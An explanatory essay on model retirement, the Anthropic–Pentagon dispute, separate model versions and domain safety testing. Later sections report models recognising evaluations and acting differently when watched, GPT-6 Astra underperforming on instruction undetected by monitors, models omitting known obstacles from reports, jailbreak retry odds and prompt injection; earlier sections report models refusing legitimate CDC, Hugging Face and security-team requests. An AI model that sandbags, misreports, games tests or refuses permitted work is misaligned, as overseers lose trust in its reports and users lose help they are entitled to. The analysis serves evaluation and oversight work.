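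A replacement model may be unavailable in a user's region even when customers elsewhere can use it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app said that its data had to stay in Canada. Google had told the developer that the app's current model would move to an extended-access scheme in October 2026, but the recommended replacements appeared to run only in other regions. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3.8 Flash became available in Canada on 9 November. The developer could not begin testing under real conditions until that date, although customers elsewhere had had the model since early September.

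On Amazon's cloud, existing customers may lose access to a model scheduled for retirement if they don't use it for 15 days. A bank that keeps an approved older model as a backup would therefore need to send it some traffic regularly.

### The risks of staying on an old version

A deployer that stays on an old model snapshot also keeps its faults. The developer can add a filter around the old model, but most improvements arrive in a new version. For example, a deployer that skipped GPT-6 Astra missed its stronger resistance to cyber misuse, and one that stayed on Opus 4.6 missed Opus 4.7's reduced sycophancy.

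How much replacing a model affects slow-moving users depends on the kind of errors involved. Errors in clinical notes often follow patterns that staff can learn. Suppose an old model makes 20 serious errors in 10,000 notes, and doctors who know its error patterns catch 15. A new model makes only 12, but they are unfamiliar and the doctors catch 6. The doctors now miss 6 errors instead of 5, even though the new model makes fewer. If they later learn to catch 9 of the 12, they will miss only 3. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hospital might reasonably delay an upgrade and still be wrong to refuse it indefinitely.

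The danger from attacks grows even when a model's behaviour stays the same, because people who want to trick a bank's agent into revealing account details can share the methods that work against it. A bank whose agent can move money therefore has more reason to upgrade quickly than a hospital whose tool drafts notes for a doctor to sign, even if both take equally long to approve a model.

Retirement dates force deployers to stop using models with known weaknesses, which some would otherwise use for years. But developers set the dates according to their need for capacity, not the severity of the faults. Anthropic lists safety risks among the downsides of retiring models. A deployer that must finish validation before a fixed date may cut testing short, so moving to a safer model can make its product less safe.

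## Customer demands and separate versions

A deployer that dislikes a developer's limits or timetable can ask for different terms. If the developer refuses, the deployer can threaten to buy elsewhere or complain in public, and a government can also use the law. Some customers want a model that refuses more requests and others want one that refuses fewer, so they don't always press for more safety.

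A customer's threat to leave has force only in proportion to the revenue the developer would lose. A hospital supplier that spends $1 million a year on Claude provides about as much revenue as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon also spent little on Claude relative to Anthropic's total revenue, but it could frighten away other customers.

### The demand for all lawful uses

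US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the commercial models. By January 2026, the policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

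The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

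Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become vital to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work together on improving their reliability. The argument about surveillance concerned the law. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Terms permitting "all lawful uses" would allow this until Congress changed the law.

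The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, and that a supplier able to forbid a lawful use has a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

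The two prohibitions probably had less practical effect than either argument suggests, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude Gov and has no technical means of enforcing the policy. Deleting the prohibition on autonomous weapons would not have made Claude any better at telling a soldier from a civilian. An officer could still have tried to use Claude in such a weapon with the prohibition in place, and the clause mostly determined who would be breaking the agreement in that case.

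### From negotiation to punishment

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Two days after the meeting, Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

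On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. A customer that can't change one developer's terms can often find another whose terms it prefers.

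Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, and it was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explained that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. In it, Amodei also offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. Michael was still negotiating, and that morning he had emailed Amodei new contract language and written that the two sides were "very close".

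The Pentagon needed more than a threat to leave because the agreement brought Anthropic little of its revenue. Spread evenly over two years, the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter it began. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even $2 billion would be twenty times what the agreement could bring in over a year. Anthropic still refused and kept the two limits on Claude, but the dispute showed other developers how much revenue they might lose by refusing.

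### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Both laws are meant to protect government systems from unsafe suppliers.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's sensitive systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
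| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Claude was a risk | No more than any other AI model | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Whether the process was fair | No, Anthropic had no hearing first | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |

Lin found that the 2010 law deals with adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that nothing in the record showed Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of an operation. But a deployed Claude Gov model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Changing the model means replacing it with a new version, which the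 Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first.

The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might alter a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect the company's moral views. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance. She added that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

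Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority gave much more weight to the way Anthropic trains Claude. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company builds in restrictions to stop the model from doing certain tasks, and that these had more than once blocked requests from government users. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

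That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon conceded in the San Francisco case that the same is true of other companies' models. The majority treated Anthropic differently because it had refused the contract term, and because weighing the risks was up to the president and the defence secretary.

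Both rulings are in force but may not be final. The military and its contractors can't build Claude into the Pentagon's systems, but other agencies can buy it and defence contractors can use it for unrelated work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

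The administration has also tried to prevent a repeat. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, calls for contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the provision. A hospital supplier would want the same guarantee if its approved model were about to be withdrawn.

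### How other customers and the public reacted

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the announcements, worried about how dealing with the company might affect them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Lin's temporary order of 26 March limited the damage by suspending the measures she was reviewing.

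The customers were afraid of losing government work. Nothing above suggests that they thought Claude had become less safe or objected to the two limits. A safety term that one customer dislikes can therefore make the developer lose business from companies that have no opinion about it.

Consumers seem to have moved the other way. In April, when the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, the judges noted some evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal. They cited a message, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), in which Amodei told staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. The ranking measures downloads, and the publicity alone could have raised it. Amodei had written the message within hours of the ban and later apologised for its tone.

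Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast, but nobody can tell how much faster it would have grown without the designation. Consumers provide only a small part of that revenue, so even a lasting rise in subscriptions would have offset only part of a loss of several billion dollars.

Retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google also backed Anthropic in court, though not as customers. But public pressure can also backfire. In Lin's reading, the government punished Anthropic for arguing its case in public and might otherwise have quietly made a deal.

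### What hospitals, banks and insurers can obtain

Hospitals, banks and insurers usually negotiate in private, so there is little public evidence of what they have asked for or won. The terms that developers and cloud companies advertise deal mostly with data handling and model retirement. Anthropic offers a configuration for US health privacy law, and Microsoft lets customers choose what happens when a model retires. These terms are useful, but they don't limit how often the model invents a test result.

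The best-documented request from a health body was for fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. The Pentagon later cited the incident as a reason for distrust, but Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

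Specialists often need help that would be risky to give to everyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused, so it used an open-weight Chinese model. Forlini (2026) cites this in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* as an example of the downside of excessive caution.

A professional customer such as a hospital may want Claude to discuss lethal drug doses with a doctor and also to be more careful about stating a dose it isn't sure of. The first request is easier to grant, because the developer can loosen a filter or a rule for one approved customer. The second may require new training data and tests, and other hospitals could benefit from a repair to the shared model without paying for it.

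Customers would have more influence if they bought together. US hospitals already buy drugs and equipment through purchasing groups, and a similar group could ask for twelve months' notice before a model is retired, or for the results of safety tests on each new version. If 500 suppliers each spending $1 million a year made the same request, a developer that refused would risk losing $500 million a year instead of $1 million. The suppliers would have less power than this comparison suggests if most of them are reluctant to switch models because they would have to repeat an approval.

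### Selling different versions

A developer can sell different versions of a model instead of choosing between customers. "Version" can refer to several arrangements, some of which barely change the model.

| Version | What the developer separates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | The model, the usage policy, monitoring and the date of replacement | Training methods, and any earlier training the models have in common |
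| Claude with the health privacy configuration | How the service handles patient data | The model |
| Claude Mythos and Claude Fable | Who has access, and the filters | Whatever training the two have in common |
| GPT-6 Astra for approved cyber testers | Access to the strongest cyber features | The model underneath |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nothing | The same weights for every customer |

Claude Gov is the most extreme case of a separate version. Commercial Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can neither read the scores nor intervene. This gives the Pentagon more freedom and stability but removes a safeguard, because the military has to notice any misuse without Anthropic's help.

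Mythos and Fable differ mainly in who can use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for defending computer systems. Anthropic briefed government officials first and later gave agencies access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA started to deploy the model that month, even as the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court. A hospital can buy Fable without any of the checks that Mythos users face, but it must accept filters that send some questions to a weaker model.

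Selling two versions of a model doesn't protect either one from a government decision that covers both. In February the US government pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits for one customer. In June it restricted the model for all customers by imposing export controls on both versions, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended access. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, report that the company resolved its latest dispute with the administration on 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned.

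### Astra's access limits and Kimi's missing data

OpenAI and Moonshot both tried to keep their newest models from helping attackers. OpenAI left the ability in GPT-6 Astra but limited who could use it, while Moonshot removed some of the relevant material from its model's training data.

When Astra launched, OpenAI gave full access to its cyber features to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. It planned to admit more customers through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model helped defenders without making misuse too easy. Everyone else depends on Astra to tell an attacker from a defender. If a hospital's security team asks for help finding a flaw in its own network, Astra may wrongly treat the request as an attack and refuse.

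It can also make the opposite mistake. In OpenAI's test, Astra complied with 8.5% of the requests it should have refused. Suppose an attacker rewords a request ten times, and each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This shows why limits on access matter even when the model refuses more than nine requests in ten. The ability is still in the weights, and any deployer's product could expose it if the safeguards fail. The calculation doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, though, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI can block a suspicious account.

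Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, so the company can't check who is using them, and users can weaken the models' refusals by fine-tuning. Moonshot therefore left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

The model's failure rate on the tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. However, its predecessor had completed only 33% of them, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

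The removal affects every customer, including those who didn't ask for it. A bank that runs the model on its own computers to look for weaknesses in its software gets a less capable assistant and can't apply for a version that includes the material. But the bank doesn't have to trust a filter that might fail or a list of approved users that might be wrong.

### When a separate version helps a slow market

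Separate versions work best when the problem lies in something the developer can set for each customer. A hospital can get an older snapshot, different filters or a looser rule on drug doses without affecting a chat app. The Pentagon's arrangement also protects it from model retirement, since Anthropic can't switch off a Claude Gov model it has delivered. A hospital could get similar control by running an open-weight model itself, but it would have to provide its own filters and repairs.

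Customers that are slow to approve new models may be cheaper to serve with a separate version. Suppose special training and testing for hospitals costs 10 for each new model. A hospital version updated with every Opus release, about six times a year, would cost 60 a year, while one updated annually would cost 10. If hospitals would together pay an extra 20 a year, only the annual version would make a profit, and it is also the one they have time to approve. The developer would still need enough spare computing power to run it.

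A fault that entered the model before the versions split is harder to avoid. If a model learned to invent facts during its initial broad training, a hospital version made from it will start with the same fault, regardless of its contract or filters. Special post-training may reduce the fault, but someone has to find it in each version. Repairs would also be delayed for a hospital version released annually, as they are for an old snapshot.

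Full separation would avoid inherited faults, but it could weaken the incentive to invest in safety. In the earlier example based on Laufer and colleagues' game, a hospital product and a chat app that shared a model both reached a safety level of 0.75. If the developer sold a separate, unrelated model for each product and paid for the safety work twice, it would invest half as much in each model, and both products would reach only 0.5. Real versions share much of their training, so the loss should be smaller.

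A partial separation can still leave people outside the slow market worse off. Once hospitals pay for their own version, the developer has less commercial reason to improve the general model's medical answers, but many people will keep asking the chat app, which uses that model, about their symptoms and medicines.

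## Shared tests and domain tests

Somebody has to check that a model is safe enough for hospital work, whether the hospital buys a special version or the ordinary one. The developer's shared evaluations provide little information about how a model handles drug lists or credit files, so these uses need domain evaluations.

### What the developer tests before release

Developers publish the results of their shared evaluations in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The card covers the models' abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and speeding up AI research, as well as OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.

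The card also covers behaviour, and some results were worse than before. According to Mowshowitz's account of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that attackers could more easily trick them into giving forbidden answers. It changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, but Mowshowitz says this only partly reversed the decline.

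The page counts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) give a rough idea of the company's priorities. The card has about two pages on health, about one on made-up answers, about 23 on alignment, and another 28 on monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving.

Some shared tests resemble a deployer's own work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company put Astra in realistic office and browsing environments and looked for unauthorised transactions, lost data and attempts to get around controls. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. A bank whose agent reads customers' emails needs both kinds of test.

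Chat users also influence which cases are tested. The September card reports on made-up answers in cases that users flagged, and OpenAI drew some of its difficult safety prompts from real use of its products. Most of OpenAI's users are consumers, so these cases probably involve homework and travel plans more often than discharge letters.

The developer's system card can't cover what the deployer adds later, such as its system prompt, its records and its rules for when a person takes over. It also may not describe the exact service the deployer buys. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its September *System Card* (2026). Hospitals buy Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters in fields such as biology, and Anthropic expects those filters to block some harmless requests. A hospital laboratory that asks about dangerous bacteria would have to find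 out for itself how often the filters block such requests.

### Why both kinds of test are needed

Testing a shared model once is far cheaper than having each deployer test it. Suppose a thorough test for deception costs $2 million and 2,000 deployers use the model. If the developer runs the test once, it costs $1,000 per deployer. If each deployer were responsible for its own test, running them all would cost $4 billion, and most deployers would skip it.

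The developer can also see more than deployers can, because its staff can study the model's internal workings and read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They can also find a fault early enough to repair it for everyone. OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive, and no deployer ever had to deal with it.

The developer doesn't know which answers are dangerous in a particular place. British laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre, and a result of 7 is only slightly high. American laboratories use milligrams per decilitre, where 7 would be an emergency. A model that copies the number correctly but gets the unit wrong could pass a general summarising test and still endanger a patient.

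The harm from a model's mistake also depends on who is using it and what tools it has. A doctor may notice a strange dose that a patient would accept. An agent that misunderstands a request does less damage if it can only describe how to block a card than if it can block the card itself. A domain evaluation can include these details.

### What a guessing rate means in a clinic

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its test has 3,000 questions in six fields, including health and law, and the models answer without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

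hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The rate is calculated over all the questions the model did not answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort.

Suppose each model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and failed on the other 400.

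| Out of 1,000 questions | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | 236 | 16 |
| Partial or not attempted | 164 | 384 |
| Net score (correct minus wrong, as a percentage) | 36.4 | 58.4 |

Astra may be the better choice for brainstorming. Someone looking for café names loses a few seconds on each bad suggestion and gets nothing from a refusal. In a clinic, a model can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one, whereas a doctor who is given no dose will look it up in a reference book.

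A simple rule shows how far apart the two uses are. If a right answer gains b compared with no answer, and a wrong one loses c, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above:

c / (b + c)

Suppose a right answer saves one minute in both brainstorming and a clinic. If a wrong answer wastes half a minute in brainstorming, the model should guess whenever it is more than 33% sure. If a wrong answer in the clinic does as much harm as losing 49 minutes, the model should answer only when it is more than 98% sure. System prompt instructions may shift the model's behaviour towards either threshold, but the developer, which has both kinds of customer, chooses the starting point in post-training.

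Public rankings give the developer only a weak reason to choose the clinic's threshold. The guessing rate makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, and accuracy on the same questions makes up 10% (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). If Astra cut its guessing rate from 59% to 4% and nothing else changed, its index score would rise by only 2.75 points out of 100.

However, a low rate doesn't by itself make a model safe to use. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of them incorrectly, so it too must have guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't get right, though it had fewer such questions. A clinic should therefore compare the number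 of wrong answers as well as the rate.

The 59% also doesn't apply directly to a finished medical product. A documentation tool gives the model the patient's record, so the model relies less on memory. The clinic needs to know whether the model still fills in missing details when the record is incomplete, which requires a test with incomplete records.

### Tests for medicine, law and banking

OpenAI, a model developer, created the best-known medical test, HealthBench. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a doctor-written rubric listing what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Dataconomy reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries contributed and have assessed over 700,000 example responses. OpenAI also uses a version called HealthBench Professional. The rubrics cover accuracy, safety and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should, according to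 Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

In a separate comparison, OpenAI had physicians answer typical health questions, and another panel of doctors compared their answers with those of GPT-5.5 Instant. Dataconomy reports that across 3,500 reviews, the panel rated the model higher for accuracy, communication and completeness. The model also missed fewer warning signs than the physicians. This is strong evidence that a current model can write good answers to patients, but weaker evidence about a tool that drafts notes, which has to record what was said and add nothing.

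Rubric scores can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and 15 for clear language and useful questions. An answer that omits this advice can still earn 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. A hospital would want to know a model's average score and how often it misses the critical item.

Several other tests come closer to products that deployers sell.

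| Test | Who wrote it | What the model has to do | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI, with physicians | Answer in 5,000 health conversations | Rubrics written by physicians |
| MLCR-AA | Wisedocs | Combine information from long, fragmented medical records | Correct reasoning across documents |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Harvey, with Artificial Analysis | Complete 120 legal tasks in 24 areas of practice | Three judges, and no credit for work with a serious invention |
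| 𝜏³-Banking | The makers of 𝜏-Knowledge, a test framework | Find the right rule and use software to help a bank's customer | Whether the agent resolves the request |

MLCR-AA is the independent medical test most relevant to the hospital documentation tool, because a patient's history may be spread over dozens of letters, one of which says that a drug was stopped. Wisedocs designed the test around the work of people who review insurance and healthcare cases, so it suits an insurer better than a doctor who needs a note from a ten-minute consultation.

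The legal test has the strictest rule about made-up facts. Judges compare the finished work with the documents supplied for the task, and work that contains one serious invention gets no credit, even if it meets every item in the rubric. The rule suits legal work because one non-existent precedent can undermine a whole filing. Hospitals could use the same rule, since one invented test result can make an otherwise accurate note unsafe.

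𝜏³-Banking tests the right combination of reading and acting for the bank's agent. Artificial Analysis now lists it as a legacy evaluation, so a bank that relied on it would need a successor. AutomationBench-AA, a newer general test, gives an agent no credit for a task if the agent breaks any of its set limits while doing it. Banks might want to copy that rule.

### Whether general scores predict domain safety

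Deployers could skip most of this work if the safest model in general tests were always the safest in hospitals. Researchers usually check this by giving many models both a general test and a hospital test, then calculating the correlation, r, between the two sets of scores. When r is 1, the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and when r is 0, they have no linear relationship.

Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of the AA-Omniscience test. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points. This suggests that models had not gained much by memorising the public questions. But both sets of questions measure the same ability in the same way, so these results don't show whether a model that scores well on them will handle a patient's record safely.

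Transfer between different qualities can be much weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62 on the Intelligence Index and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, but Astra's guessing rate is 59% at maximum effort and Carbon's is 4% at medium effort. The different effort settings make the comparison inexact, but models with nearly the same general score can still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer.

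A new version can also improve overall but get worse at something a deployer needs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. In different tests, OpenAI also found that the new models leave out known obstacles. Both findings concern computer work, and it is unclear whether the models would make similar omissions in clinical notes. A hospital would have good reason to check, since a reader may not notice that a note omits an allergy.

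Even a high correlation would be a poor basis for choosing between leading models. Suppose general and medical scores had a correlation of 0.9, and medical scores varied between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. After taking the general score into account, the remaining standard deviation would be:

15 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 6.5

About one model in three would then score more than 6.5 points above or below its predicted medical score. A hospital could use the general score to separate weak models from strong ones, but couldn't rely on it to decide which of two strong models to buy.

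General tests are still useful for ruling models out. A model that often hides its mistakes in office work is a bad candidate for a hospital, whatever it scores on HealthBench. But a good general result does not show that a model is fit for a hospital, because the model may not know the hospital's drug list or may get a unit wrong.

### When each part passes and the product fails

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testing the model and the finished application separately leaves a gap. Each part of a product, such as a prompt, a database or a filter, can change what the next one receives. They call the combined effect a cascade.

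Their main example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis. The system then retrieves a crisis plan, and the language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. A passing complaint has become a formal report to the employer, although each part did roughly what its makers intended.

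The hospital documentation tool could fail in a similar way. The search software might retrieve an old medicine list because it is the longest match, and the model might summarise it faithfully. A formatting step might then cut the note to one page, removing the list's date. The model's summary would pass a test, but the doctor would see a drug that the patient stopped taking in March.

Such failures are hard to trace because the parts interact and each request may take a different path through the system. An agent that chooses its own tools makes tracing harder, since it may combine them in a way nobody has tested.

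Neumann and Singh support the argument with a survey of how researchers audit language models and with invented examples. They did no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how often cascades cause harm or how many of them ordinary tests miss. They cite earlier evidence that performance declines in chains of small AI models. Something similar happened within one developer with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, in which several changes together seem to have weakened a safeguard.

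The argument also applies less strongly to tests of a complete product. A hospital that runs 1,000 realistic cases through the whole documentation tool will probably notice the outdated medicine list if some of the cases include one. Neumann and Singh accept that such a test can catch a bad result, but argue that it may not reveal the cause and will miss failures that require an unusual combination of conditions. The result may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to switch the tool off, but the supplier needs to know the cause to repair it.

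Testing every combination would be too expensive. A tool with six parts, each available in two versions, has 64 possible combinations, and replacing the model means retesting half of them if both versions of every other part stay in use. A supplier can test fewer combinations by fixing the versions of its other parts. It can also record what each part receives and passes on, an approach similar to the tracing methods Neumann and Singh recommend.

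### Models that recognise a test

Any test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

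Anthropic examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this had affected what the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

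The 96% and the 43% are compatible, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The size and direction of any change in its behaviour matter more to a deployer. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report offers little or no estimate of these.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, it breaks the rule in about 10 of those and about 2 of the other 40. The measured rate is 1.2%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 5% if the model never suspected a test there. With only 40 unsuspecting runs, the testers couldn't estimate the difference with any confidence.

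OpenAI reports the same trend, with GPT-6.2 Astra showing more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads the new model's similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse. His worry is reasonable, but without a measure of how recognising tests affects behaviour, the scores also fit a model that hasn't changed much.

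Tests of ability have a related weakness. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Although the model was following instructions, the experiment shows that a low score on a test of a dangerous ability no longer proves that a model lacks it.

Signs that a test is under way should affect a model's results less on tests of medical knowledge than on tests of honesty or obedience. A model that hasn't learned the right dose of a rare drug can't supply it just because it detects those signs. But it may become more likely to admit that it doesn't have the answer, or to stay within a bank's list of permitted actions.

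Domain tests may be easy for a model to recognise because they use tidy case histories and made-up patients. Tests built from real cases are harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital could run a similar test by having a new version draft notes for last week's consultations. Nobody would use the drafts in treatment, and doctors could compare them with the notes they had signed. The developer usually cannot obtain the patient data this requires or permission to use it.

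### Who could test at the pace of releases

Independent companies can keep up with general testing. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6.2 on the day of the release. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis and another tester, Vals AI, had results by the next day. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that they found no major advance, although OpenAI promoted the model as its most intelligent. They did confirm a large fall in made-up answers.

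Domain tests take longer when specialists have to grade them. If a doctor needs three minutes for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, grading one model's answers takes 250 hours. Repeating that for Anthropic's twelve launch dates in 2026 would take 3,000 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. AI models can grade the answers much faster, but the *Pander Score* results showed that using a different AI judge can change a score considerably. A practical compromise is to have a model grade everything and doctors check 200 answers, which takes the doctors 10 hours.

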